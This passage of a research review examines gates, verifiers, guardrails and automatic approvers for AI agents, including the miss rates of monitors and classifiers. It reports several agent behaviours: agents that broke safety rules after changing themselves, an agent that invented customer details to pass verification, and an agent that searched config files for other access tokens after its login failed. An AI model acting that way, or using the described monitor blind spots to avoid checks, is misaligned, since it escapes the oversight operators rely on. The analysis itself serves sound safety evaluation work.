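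When the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25, a gate without the correction for bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates, while the corrected gate accepted none.

A gate this cautious would be hard to use on an ordinary benchmark. With 100 tests in each sample, the two square roots for the first update add up to 0.94. An update that left the protected ability unchanged would score about −0.94 on the second check, far below −0.20, so the gate would refuse practically everything. Lonkar's formula uses worst-case bounds, and less conservative statistics would need fewer tests. But an evaluator who sees a gate refuse most new tools should find out how much evidence its decisions were based on before concluding that the tools were bad or the policy too strict.

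#### What an agent learns from refusals

Refusals can change what an agent asks for later. In their study of the fixed ceiling, Qin and colleagues attribute each refused proposal to one of three causes: the agent hasn't learned that this kind of action is forbidden, it ignores what it has learned, or no permitted alternative exists. An agent can improve on the first two with experience, but the third is a capability gap, which better behaviour won't close.

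To test learning, they had agents write a general rule from the record of earlier refusals and apply it to new decisions. The rate of forbidden proposals fell for all three models in this experiment:

| Model | Without a record of refusals | With the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34% | 0% |
| Qwen | 43% | 26% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 43% |

With only seven new tasks per model, none of these differences is statistically significant when compared task by task. Rules learned from scrambled records, which paired refusals with the wrong reasons, worked at least as well as rules learned from the unscrambled ones. The agents had apparently learned some general caution and to avoid the broad kinds of action in the records, rather than the operator's specific rule.

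A generally cautious agent avoids pointless attempts, but it might also hold back requests that the gate would grant. A capability-gap benchmark could test this by giving the agent several tasks where refusal is correct, then one where the supplier's folder is available on request. If the agent asks for the folder less often than in a fresh session, the earlier refusals have added to the governance cost.

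### What agents adopt without a gate

Whether a gate is worth these drawbacks depends on what agents do when nothing checks their changes. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools while doing ordinary work for a fictional user. They then switched off changes and tested the agents on new tasks, giving the same tests to paired agents that had never changed themselves. The experiment has a fixed arm and an open arm, but no gated arm.

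Although the tasks contained no attacks, agents caused harm by making changes that were useful in one setting and unsafe in another. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default.

Across 720 tests with three models, the agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. But they broke a safety rule in 316 tests (43.9%), while the unchanged agents broke none.

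The zero is largely a result of how Das and colleagues selected the tests. They started from tests that the unchanged agent had passed safely, then rewrote each one up to five times in search of a version where only the changed agent failed. All the candidate versions together give a less dramatic comparison:

| | Changed agents | Unchanged agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety failures in the 720 final tests | 316 (43.9%) | 0 |
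| Safety failures in all 3,435 candidates | 1,105 (32.2%) | 833 (24.3%) |

The difference across all candidates is about 8 points, not 44. Even 8 points may exceed the effect in ordinary work, because the search favoured tests that separate the two agents. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, though, since only the changed agent failed on 514 candidates and only the unchanged agent failed on 242. Many of these candidates are versions of the same task, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate tasks would.

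The gain in completed tasks can also mislead, because an agent can break a safety rule while completing a task. With 340 completed tests and 316 unsafe ones, the changed agents may have completed anywhere from 24 to 340 tests safely. The unchanged agents completed 257, all of them safely. The totals therefore don't show whether ungated learning increased the number of tests completed safely. A gate experiment should report tasks completed without a violation alongside the usual success rate, since a gate that lowers overall success might still raise this number.

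Judges running on Kimi K2.5, one of the three models under test, graded both completion and safety. The agents never saw the safety verdicts, so they couldn't adapt to them, but the judges may overlook the same problems as an agent built on the same model.

Changes to tools and skills led to the most safety failures, in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before an answer goes out. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% after changes to tools, because a harmful default in a tool's code may not appear in the reasoning of the agent that calls it. This is a good reason to inspect a new tool before the agent keeps it, as the robot's gate does,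 instead of relying on checking each later answer.

### What each design is missing

| Study | What the agent lacked | What the gate controlled | What graded the result | Missing arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, robot upgrades | Newer versions of skills it already had | Which versions it installed | The simulation | Supplied |
| Sidik and Rokach, AgentDojo test | Tools outside the selected set | The tools on offer and each call | The benchmark's measures | Gated and open, since the agent couldn't ask for a hidden tool |
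| Qin and colleagues, program repair | Access to protected files that the tasks didn't need | Each edit | A check that ungated agents could alter | Fixed and supplied |
| Zhang, scripted tasks | Permission for forbidden operations | Each operation | Programmed checks | All four, since a script replaced the agent |
| Zhang, four kinds of work | Nothing the tasks required | Each operation | Checks written for each task | Fixed, open and supplied |
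| Lonkar, simulated updates | No agent took part | Which updates to accept | Values set in advance | All four |
| Das and colleagues, self-changing agents | Instructions, memory procedures and tools it might develop | Nothing | Language-model judges | Gated and supplied |

The robot experiment would need the fewest additions. Its designers could remove the placing skill at the start, use only tasks that end with an object in the right position, and offer the robot both good and faulty versions of the missing skill. A false denial would then usually cause a failure, because the robot would have no older version to use. A control condition in which the robot starts with a good version would show how many of the remaining failures are unrelated to the gate.

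For software agents, Das and colleagues' paired design already includes the fixed and open arms. A researcher could add an arm in which a gate reviews each change before the agent keeps it. The researcher would have to choose the tests before any agent runs, or by a rule that treats all the arms alike. Otherwise, they could search for tests that only the ungated agent fails, which would make almost any gate look good.

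## Experiments with a gate on single actions

In another group of experiments, the agent keeps the same tools and the gate allows or blocks each action, such as a refund, an email or a change to a bank record. Most of these studies also run the agent without the gate, so they measure something close to governance cost, but on tasks that the agent could mostly do already.

The results only partly carry over to gated acquisition. A request for the supplier's folder is itself an action, and a gate can misjudge it in the same ways as a refund. But an agent that may not issue a refund can often explain why and pass the customer to a person, while the ledger agent has nothing else to try without the folder. The same gate will therefore probably reduce success more on capability-gap tasks than it does here. These studies also have no true fixed arm, so they don't measure acquisition dependence.

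### Gates that lowered success

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss. Its agents handle 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank and must verify a customer's identity before changing any record. A program checks the final database and whether the agent made the required calls.

One of their agents works through a fixed series of phases: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Ordinary code chooses the phase, and in each phase the agent can call only some of its tools. If the agent reaches the execution phase without having verified the customer, the code sends it back. These are the success rates with and without the phases:

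| Model | Documents supplied: no phases | Documents supplied: phases | Agent must search: no phases | Agent must search: phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2% | 20.0% | 21.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7% | 38.8% | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 14.7% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 9.4% |

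With documents supplied, the loss is statistically significant for every model except Qwen. DeepSeek-v4-Pro lost more than half its successes and became no safer, since it changed a record before verifying the customer in 4.4% of tasks with the phases and 4.3% without them. Because the check applies to the phase rather than the call, a forbidden change can go through if the code puts the agent in the wrong phase.

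The gate probably accounts for only part of this loss. The phased agent also has a task queue, a rule for ordering tasks, limits on retries and a component that makes the model answer again after the wrong type of response. Lim and colleagues introduced all of these together. For DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the share of record changes with the right details fell from 72.2% to 53.3%, so the additional components seem to have made the agent worse at work the policy allowed.

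The last two columns of the table come closer to an acquisition experiment. The agent always has 14 tools, but a task may require some of 51 others, whose names end in random digits and appear only in the bank's documents. An agent that has to search for the documents must find those names before it can use the tools. Without the phases, searching reduced success by 13.5 to 38 points. Most of that drop is probably acquisition loss, although the agent is also searching for the bank's rules, which are in the same documents.

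The phases reduced success less when the agent had to search. Across the five models, they removed a net 73 successes from 453 paired tasks (16 percentage points) with documents supplied, and 13 from 474 (3 points) with search. An agent that never finds the right tool fails with or without a gate. These real runs show the effect predicted earlier for agents that rarely notice a gap.

#### Closing one of two routes

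In *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026), a model proposes updates to a record, and a separate controller sends each update to one of two servers. Only one server is the valid target at any moment. With both routes open, the system completed 428 of 450 episodes (95.1%). When Zhong and Zhu removed the route to the second server, which some tasks needed, the controller could only use the first server or wait, and the system completed 410 episodes (91.1%).

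In all 18 lost episodes, the controller stopped when the task needed the second server. The average loss of 4 points therefore depends on how many test episodes needed this closed route, and half the episodes would have failed if that many had needed it.

Zhong and Zhu recorded each model's proposals once and replayed them in every condition. No model could react to the closed route, so the experiment doesn't measure how an agent copes with a refusal. The three model families completed 137, 137 and 136 episodes under the restriction, which suggests that the result depended on the schedule of server changes and hardly at all on the model.

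#### Permitted operations that the system refused

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured false denials directly, using the kind of per-operation rate that Ray calls utility loss. The system checks an agent's commands and file changes against a policy before running them in a sandbox. It refused 6 of 54 benign operations (11.1%, 95% interval 5.2% to 22.2%). An earlier count of 11 included five read-only operations that Jing's model of the sandbox had wrongly classified as writes.

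The policy check refused none of the 54. It allows writes to the workspace and to a temporary folder, but the sandbox allows them only in the session's working directory, so the policy check could approve an operation that the sandbox then blocked. An evaluator who logged only the policy check would have found no false denials.

The share of tasks that fail could differ from the 11% refusal rate, because each test case is a single operation and no agent gets a chance to save the file somewhere else. The refusals also aren't independent, because they depend on location. An agent that habitually writes to the temporary folder would be refused repeatedly, while one that keeps to the working directory might never be refused.

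The rate also depends on how the evaluator counts requests for approval. Jing counts them as approved, assuming that a lone agent may be able to approve its own requests. This makes models look very permissive when only a written instruction tells them to seek approval. Claude Opus 5 counted as carrying out 29 of 30 benign cases while asking for confirmation in 28% of its calls on them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash counted as carrying out all 30 while asking in 62.7%. If nobody is there to answer, these requests are refusals in practice, so a benchmark should report them separately.

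### Gates that left success about the same

After the poor result with phases, Lim and colleagues tried a much simpler gate. The agent keeps all its tools and chooses its own steps. If it tries to change a record before successfully verifying the customer, the gate blocks the call and returns an instruction to verify first. DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded on 49.0% of tasks with this gate and 46.2% without it. None of its 467 record changes came before verification.

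The gain of 2.8 points could easily be chance, since repeating a condition changed the result by up to about three tasks. Without the gate, the agent broke the rule in only 4 of 93 tasks. The gate therefore had few opportunities to do harm, so the absence of a loss is weaker evidence that it is harmless than it seems.

Recorded runs can't show how much a gate will lower an agent's success rate, as Ray's two systems demonstrated, but they can set an upper limit on the loss. Until the first refusal, the agent behaves the same with or without a gate of this kind, so the gate can remove only successes in which it would have refused something. Here the loss is at most 4.3 points, apart from chance variation. The limit doesn't apply to a gate that also changes the prompt or uses up the agent's budget before refusing anything.

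Haiku 4.5 would be a better subject for this test. It changed records before verification in 41.7% of tasks with documents supplied, so the gate would often have refused a change. Three small open models made only 0.33 to 0.54 record changes per task, compared with 3.5 to 5.3 for the larger models. A gate on those changes would appear to barely reduce the small models' performance, because they rarely got far enough to attempt one.

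The simulated customer also affects how often a gate acts. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the verification rule in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. All arms of a gate experiment therefore need to use the same simulated customer, preferably one that answers questions as a real customer would.

The simple gate increased the cost of running the agent from $0.0091 to $0.0224 per task. Lim and colleagues attribute this to longer conversations. That is a large increase for a rule the agent broke in only four tasks without the gate, so the logs would be worth checking for other changes.

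#### Messages held for the user's approval

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested Fo, an assistant from their employer, Wajo AI, that sends emails, shops and makes bookings. They ran Fo with and without its guardrails in a simulated world of people and businesses, and graded the final state of the mailboxes and business records.

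| | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errands completed | 70% | 71% |
| Traps that ended without a violation | 88% | 94% |
| Matched cases in which acting was right | 93% | 91% |
| Trap tasks with the goal met and no violation | 81% | 85% |

In a task-by-task comparison, the guardrails raised completion of ordinary errands by 0.5 points. The 2-point drop in the matched cases is a better indication of false denials, because each case differs from a trap only in the detail that makes it right to act. However, that drop is small enough to be due to chance.

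The guardrails rarely end a task. If the assistant tries to email someone the user hasn't approved, the guardrail holds the message and the assistant asks the user. A privacy guardrail removes a private detail and usually sends the rest. With the guardrails, the simulated user answered slightly more questions, 0.82 per trap run instead of 0.77. But this user always replies, at least to the first few questions, and a real person in a meeting may not.

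Some of the guardrails' mistakes don't appear in the scores. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed something the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates. These removals didn't change any task's grade, although the recipient sometimes lacked information they needed, so evaluators should read a sample of the actions that a gate altered as well as measuring the success rate. Another guardrail keeps the assistant from using its task list in an email thread with outsiders, so it can't log a supplier's reply there, which left some tasks incomplete.

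#### Extra computation in place of lost success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, added a checking model to agents for airline and retail customer service. A planner chooses the next step, an actor proposes a reply or tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it with a reason. The same language model plays all three roles. In the version below, the verifier's prompt includes explicit policy rules:

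| Model and domain | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Model calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 2.2 times as many | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |

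None of the differences in success is clearly larger than the variation between runs, so the "tax" in the title is mostly computation. The planner uses some of that computation, and the agent without a verifier has no planner, so the experiment can't isolate how much computation checking adds.

Sah and colleagues limited conversations to 15 or 30 turns, and rejected proposals didn't count as turns. Under a token limit, the extra computation might have made the agent run out before finishing some tasks.

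After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without the verifier and 9.3% with it. After ten turns, the gap was 2 points. In retail, the version with the verifier was ahead after five turns, by 6.7% to 4.1%. Both five-turn differences could be chance, so these results don't establish that the verifier lowers success more when time is short. They also don't measure how the verifier affects longer tasks, because they only track completion by the number of turns used.

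### When a refusal saves the task

A gate can increase success, as in the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, if the forbidden action would itself have ruined the result.

In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, for example, a customer asked to cancel a ticket and get a full refund, claiming to have booked it ten hours earlier. The reservation was more than a day old, in basic economy and without insurance, so the policy ruled out a refund. The agent was about to cancel it anyway, but the verifier rejected the plan, listed those facts and suggested a transfer to a human. The agent then explained the rule, held firm when the customer insisted, and made the transfer. It passed the task, which it would probably have failed if it had cancelled the ticket.

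The same verifier could also leave an agent stuck. In 28 episodes, it rejected three of the actor's proposals in a row for the same reason, and the system then let the third one through so that the conversation could continue. Only one of those episodes succeeded. Because of this fallback, the verifier isn't a sound gate in Ray's sense, but the fallback was too rare to affect the results much. Counting all 28 episodes as failures would lower one published success rate by 0.3 points and leave the others unchanged.

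The net effect on success can be written as

change in success = R × a − L × (1 − b)

R is the share of runs in which the gate stops an action that would have ruined the task, and a is the chance that the agent then succeeds. L is the share of runs that would have succeeded without the gate but in which it refuses an action, and b is the chance that the agent then recovers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 20%, a is 30%, L is 15% and b is 60%. The gate saves 6 tasks in every 100 and loses 6, so the success rate doesn't change. A net change near zero can therefore come from a gate that rarely acts or from one that saves many tasks and loses about as many. Comparing the arms task by task distinguishes these cases.

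The formula also shows why these experiments may overestimate success on capability-gap tasks. If the gate refuses the only thing that would close the gap, the agent can't recover, so b is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, success falls by 9 points.

### Why the effects differ

The gates differ in what they check and in what an agent can do after a refusal:

| Gate | Success without → with | What it checks | What the agent can do after a refusal |
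|---|---|---|---|
| Phases (Lim and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-Pro) | 46.2% → 20.0% | The phase that the code has assigned | Use the tools of that phase |
| One route closed (Zhong and Zhu) | 95.1% → 91.1% | Which server is valid | Nothing |
| Verifier (Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, airline) | 22.7% → 23.3% | A model's judgment of the proposal | Revise the proposal |
| Guardrails (Olieslagers and colleagues) | 70% → 71% | Messages and other actions | Ask the user, or send an edited message |
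| Verification first (Lim and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-Pro) | 46.2% → 49.0% | Whether verification has succeeded | Verify the customer and try again |

The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and graders also differ. The two gates by Lim and colleagues are the best evidence that precision matters, since they enforce the same rule on the same tasks with the same model. One gate checks the fact that the rule is about, while the other relies on the code's estimate of the conversation's stage and restricts many actions unrelated to verification.

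Even an exact rule needs the right information. In another condition, Zhong and Zhu kept both routes open but didn't tell the controller which server was valid, and it completed none of the 450 episodes. This result follows from the design, because they had programmed the controller to wait when it couldn't be sure. But a cautious gate without the operator's list of approved folders would have the same problem.

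A precise rule can also be the wrong one to enforce. Sah and colleagues report that their verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, yet almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's successes were free of violations. In retail, nearly all the model's violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the made-up details, and the agent completed the task.

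The verifier would probably not have stopped that search, because it is instructed to approve any tool that looks up an identity. A gate that only checks whether verification succeeded has a similar weakness if an agent can pass verification with invented details. The gate also needs to check that the customer supplied those details.

The wording of a refusal probably also matters. Refusals from the gate that required verification included the missing step, and those from the airline verifier suggested a transfer. But the stuck agents also got a reason each time, so an explanation isn't always enough. None of these experiments changed the message while keeping the gate's decisions the same. An easy test would be to give agents in one arm only "access denied" and also tell those in another how to request access. In a capability-gap benchmark, the second message gives away part of the task,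 so the evaluator should report the two arms separately.

Better wording in a refusal can help only if a permitted route exists, so it would not have made the 18 episodes that needed the second server succeed. For the ledger agent, whether a folder is refused outright or available on request matters more than how the refusal is worded.

#### A written procedure instead of a gate

An operator can also put the rules in the prompt and rely on the agent to follow them. Lim and colleagues gave agents three files that explained the bank's procedures, how to deal with customers and how to search the documents, but nothing enforced these instructions.

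The files helped agents that had to search for documents and, if anything, hurt agents that already had them. On tasks where only one of the two agents succeeded, the agent with the files won 37 and lost 22 when the agents had to search, and won 36 and lost 49 when they already had the documents. Neither result is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two win rates is (p = 0.016). The files apparently make up for missing information and slightly distract an agent that isn't missing any.

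As a safeguard, they were useful but incomplete. They reduced Haiku's rule-breaking from 41.7% of tasks to 15.6%, but its success rate also fell from 25.0% to 15.6%. With search, they reduced its rule-breaking from 12.5% to 1.0% without lowering its success rate. If an experiment adds a gate and a written procedure together, researchers can't tell which one changed the result. If the gated arm's prompt explains the policy, the open arm's prompt should too.

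### After a refusal or a failed call

Sah and colleagues write that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and looped or stalled. Their other figures suggest that refusals were less disruptive than this implies. More than 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections consisted of a single rejection, so the agent's next proposal usually satisfied the verifier, and loops of three were rare.

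The 85% seems to be the share of episodes with an intervention that ended in failure. Weighting the published success rates by the number of interventions gives about 14.5% success, which leaves 85.5%. These agents fail most tasks anyway:

| What happened during the episode | Success |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| At least one rejection, no tool error | 18.7% |
| At least one tool error, no rejection | 13.1% |
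| Both | 7.7% |

Episodes with a rejection but no tool error did 2.6 points worse than episodes with neither. Harder tasks probably get more rejections, so the verifier may not have caused even that small difference. Tool errors were more strongly associated with failure, and episodes with both did worst. A gate experiment should therefore log rejections and tool errors separately, or a faulty tool may make the gate look harmful.

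Weak agents often repeat themselves when they run into trouble. In the bank tasks, the small model Gemma-4 hit the step limit in 82 of 92 runs, and made the same call at least five times in each of those 82. In one run, all 27 of its tool calls searched for the same customer name. Another small model, LFM-2.5, made 20 calls to tools that didn't exist. Neither habit does much damage beyond the failed task, but an agent with either one will also do badly in the gated arm, where it may have to repeat a call after approval or find a different route after a refusal.

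Using a more powerful tool is a riskier response, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tries to train agents not to do it. A failed call can make escalation seem justified. If the ledger agent's file reader times out, the agent might use an administrator account to copy the whole shared drive, when a second attempt with the file reader would have worked.

A benchmark could test for this by making the narrow tool fail once with a temporary error while a broader tool remains available. An agent that retries can finish the task without extra privilege. Running the test with and without labels for each tool's privilege level could show whether the agent escalates because it doesn't recognise the difference or because it disregards it. A third version, in which the narrow tool never recovers and the policy allows the broader one, would identify agents that have merely learned never to escalate.

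### Success with more privilege than the task needed

An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that copied the whole shared drive from one that opened the right folder. Sah and colleagues divide success into safe and unsafe, which covers actions that break the policy. Successes that use unneeded privilege require a third category, because the policy may allow the administrator account even though the task doesn't require it.

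Suppose the successes in the example of 100 tasks divide as follows (invented numbers):

| | Gated | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with no more privilege than needed | 55 | 52 |
| Solved with unneeded privilege | 3 | 18 |
| All solved | 58 | 70 |

The governance cost is still 12 points. But the gate increased the number of tasks solved with suitable access by 3, and the whole loss comes from successes that used excessive access. An operator who saw only the totals might loosen the gate to recover the 12 points, and so bring back the excessive access it was meant to prevent.

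Some of the 15 excessive successes may have disappeared because of false denials. A refusal is a false denial if the policy allowed the broader tool, even though a narrower one would have been enough for the task. If the gate correctly refused the broader tool and the narrow one still worked, an agent that then gave up has stalled. Better training might help that agent, as might a refusal message that names the narrow tool.

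Counting these successes as failures would also be misleading, because the company did get its reconciliation. It would confuse an agent that can't do the work with one that does it carelessly. Reporting the two kinds of success side by side avoids this.

To do so, the designer has to decide in advance how much privilege is enough for each task. In a capability-gap benchmark, much of this is already decided, because each task specifies the capability it withholds. In the reconciliation task, the missing capability is read access to one folder for the length of the job. If an agent gains write access, access to a second supplier's folder, or a credential that still works after the job ends, the grader can record the excess from the permission log, even if the agent never uses it.

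## Approvals and denials in systems in use

In the experiments so far, a program, a model or a simulated user decided each request, so the agent mostly got an answer at once. A deployed agent may have to wait for a person, who may be busy or may approve the request without reading it. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI and describe their own coding agents.

### What a high approval rate means

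Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before changing a file or running most commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither post describes the sample, so the rise could mean that users pay less attention, that agents make better requests, or that the prompts users still see are of a different kind.

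An approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is checking. If 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, while a reviewer who approved all 10 dangerous ones and rejected 30 harmless ones would approve 97%. A steady rate could also come from a reviewer that has stopped checking, like the model in Wang and Qi's study that gave all its inputs the same score. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, partly because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. But plans also involve matters of taste, so even a careful user would probably reject more plans than individual requests.

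Users approve 97% of prompts, so at most 3% of prompts can be good requests that were denied. At most 15% of tasks with five typical requests would include such a denial. The main drawbacks of human approval are therefore probably the time and attention it takes. However, the 97% is an average across all kinds of prompts, and users may be more reluctant to grant new access than to let an agent run a test.

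### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts may stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, but allowed 6 that testers had rejected.

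Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain this drop, but it can't explain most of the approvals, since testers approved about 83% even at the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

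The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. A gate that blocked every request would have scored 100% in this study, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers and the automatic approver refused, or whether the coding tasks succeeded.

Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

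### Fewer requests

A sandbox can make many permission requests unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the operating system limits which directories an agent can change and which network hosts it can reach. Commands run without approval inside those limits, and the user gets a prompt when the agent tries to go beyond them. The sandbox removed 84% of permission prompts in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic didn't report whether it affected task success.

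A sandbox may help an agent with a capability gap much less. If the agent needs data from a network host outside the sandbox, its request still triggers a prompt. A sandbox could remove most prompts from ordinary work but none from a capability-gap task.

A company can also have an agent, rather than a person, decide on approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how the company does this in Codex, its coding agent. When the main agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, a separate reviewer agent approves or denies the request. After a denial, the main agent has to find a safer way or ask the user.

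On a sample of internal traffic from March 2026, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests. The approval rate was 99.93% when actions that stayed inside the sandbox were also counted. The refusal rate was therefore 0.9% per request and 0.07% per action, so about 8% of actions needed a review (0.07 / 0.9) if all the sandboxed actions went ahead. The rate per request is the relevant one for a capability-gap task, because the agent can't finish without making a request.

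OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests users had approved, so a refusal means the reviewer disagreed with a user. If users approve requests by habit, some of those refusals may be correct.

### Errors by automatic approvers

Anthropic's version, auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review. A classifier checks most other actions, including attempts to start a sub-agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks only those.

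On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

Other tests of auto mode gave very different miss rates:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Cases | Missed |
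|---|---|---|
| Real actions beyond what users had authorized, collected by Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside, by Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | not stated | 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests to change computer systems | 128 | 81% |

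The last result is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a secondhand report, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which the classifier doesn't review. The tests used different versions of the classifier, but much of the spread in results probably comes from the difficulty of the cases. Even the 17% miss rate on the 52 real actions is based on only about 9 misses, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%.

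In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

When an agent tries to acquire something, the difficult question is also whether the user has consented. The classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent's login failed and it began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode should block that, because the tokens might belong to a different task. But an agent that legitimately needs a new credential may look similar, so the 0.4% error rate on everyday traffic is weak evidence of how often the classifier would block a legitimate acquisition.

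Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions include at least one refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. Supporting that claim would require checking which refusals were correct and whether the agent still finished the task.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, the process ends instead. Benchmarks often run agents this way, so three refusals in a row could end a run that a user would have kept going. An evaluator who wants to predict success in interactive use should simulate the user as well as the classifier.

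### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it.

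Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and intervene more while the agent works. Some of the difference may arise because users who keep using the product differ from those who stop, or because experienced users give it harder tasks. An interruption isn't necessarily a refusal. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Counting every interruption as a denial would therefore overstate how often users refuse, but much of their oversight would be missed if only answers to prompts were recorded.

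The same study has rare data on capability gaps in ordinary work. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access, and another 11% were to get approval for an action. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

The 12% is a share of stops, so it isn't an estimate of q, the share of tasks with a capability gap. If, hypothetically, the agent stopped once each in 20% of its tasks and never in the rest, 2.4% of tasks would include a request for missing access. That 2.4% would still leave out gaps the agent didn't notice and gaps it closed without asking, for example by using a token it found.

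### The time a success rate leaves out

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in ten minutes to complete a task, and five of them need approval. If each answer takes four minutes and the agent can't work in the meantime, the requests add 20 minutes. The task now takes 30 minutes, but the success rate is the same as with instant answers.

The delay can still greatly reduce how much work gets done. In eight hours, an agent that does one task at a time could attempt 48 tasks without the waits and 16 with them. If it succeeds at 58% of tasks either way, the waits cut the number it completes from about 28 to about 9. An operator could recover much of the lost work by running other tasks during the waits, though each result would still arrive 20 minutes late.

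Tallam's five-plane architecture has one component that decides whether an agent may act and four that enforce the decision, on the network, identities, devices and data. It includes three measures that help describe such costs:

- **Escalation rate** is the share of actions the gate sends to a person, here 5 out of 100. Tallam recommends a target range, because a very low rate may leave serious actions unreviewed and a very high one exhausts the reviewers.
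- **False-deny rate**, the share of actions wrongly blocked, is zero in this example, so a gate can be costly without making any wrong refusals.
- **Latency overhead** is the time the gate adds to each action, relative to the time the action takes anyway. The waits add an average of 12 seconds to actions that take 6, an overhead of 200%.

In Tallam's prototype, which was tested without a real agent or human reviewer, an automatic decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. If a person needs four minutes to answer a request, speeding up the automatic decisions would save almost no time, while halving the number of requests would save ten minutes. Tallam warns that people who get too many requests with too little context may approve them all, which would make the escalation rate look healthy even though nobody was really reviewing them.

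An average wait can hide what users experience. If four answers arrive after 15 seconds and one after 19 minutes, the average is four minutes. The evaluator should therefore report the median and the longest waits, and count overlapping waits only once. The evaluator should also report the time a person spends reviewing separately. If each request takes 30 seconds to read, five requests take two and a half minutes of a reviewer's time, however long the agent waits.

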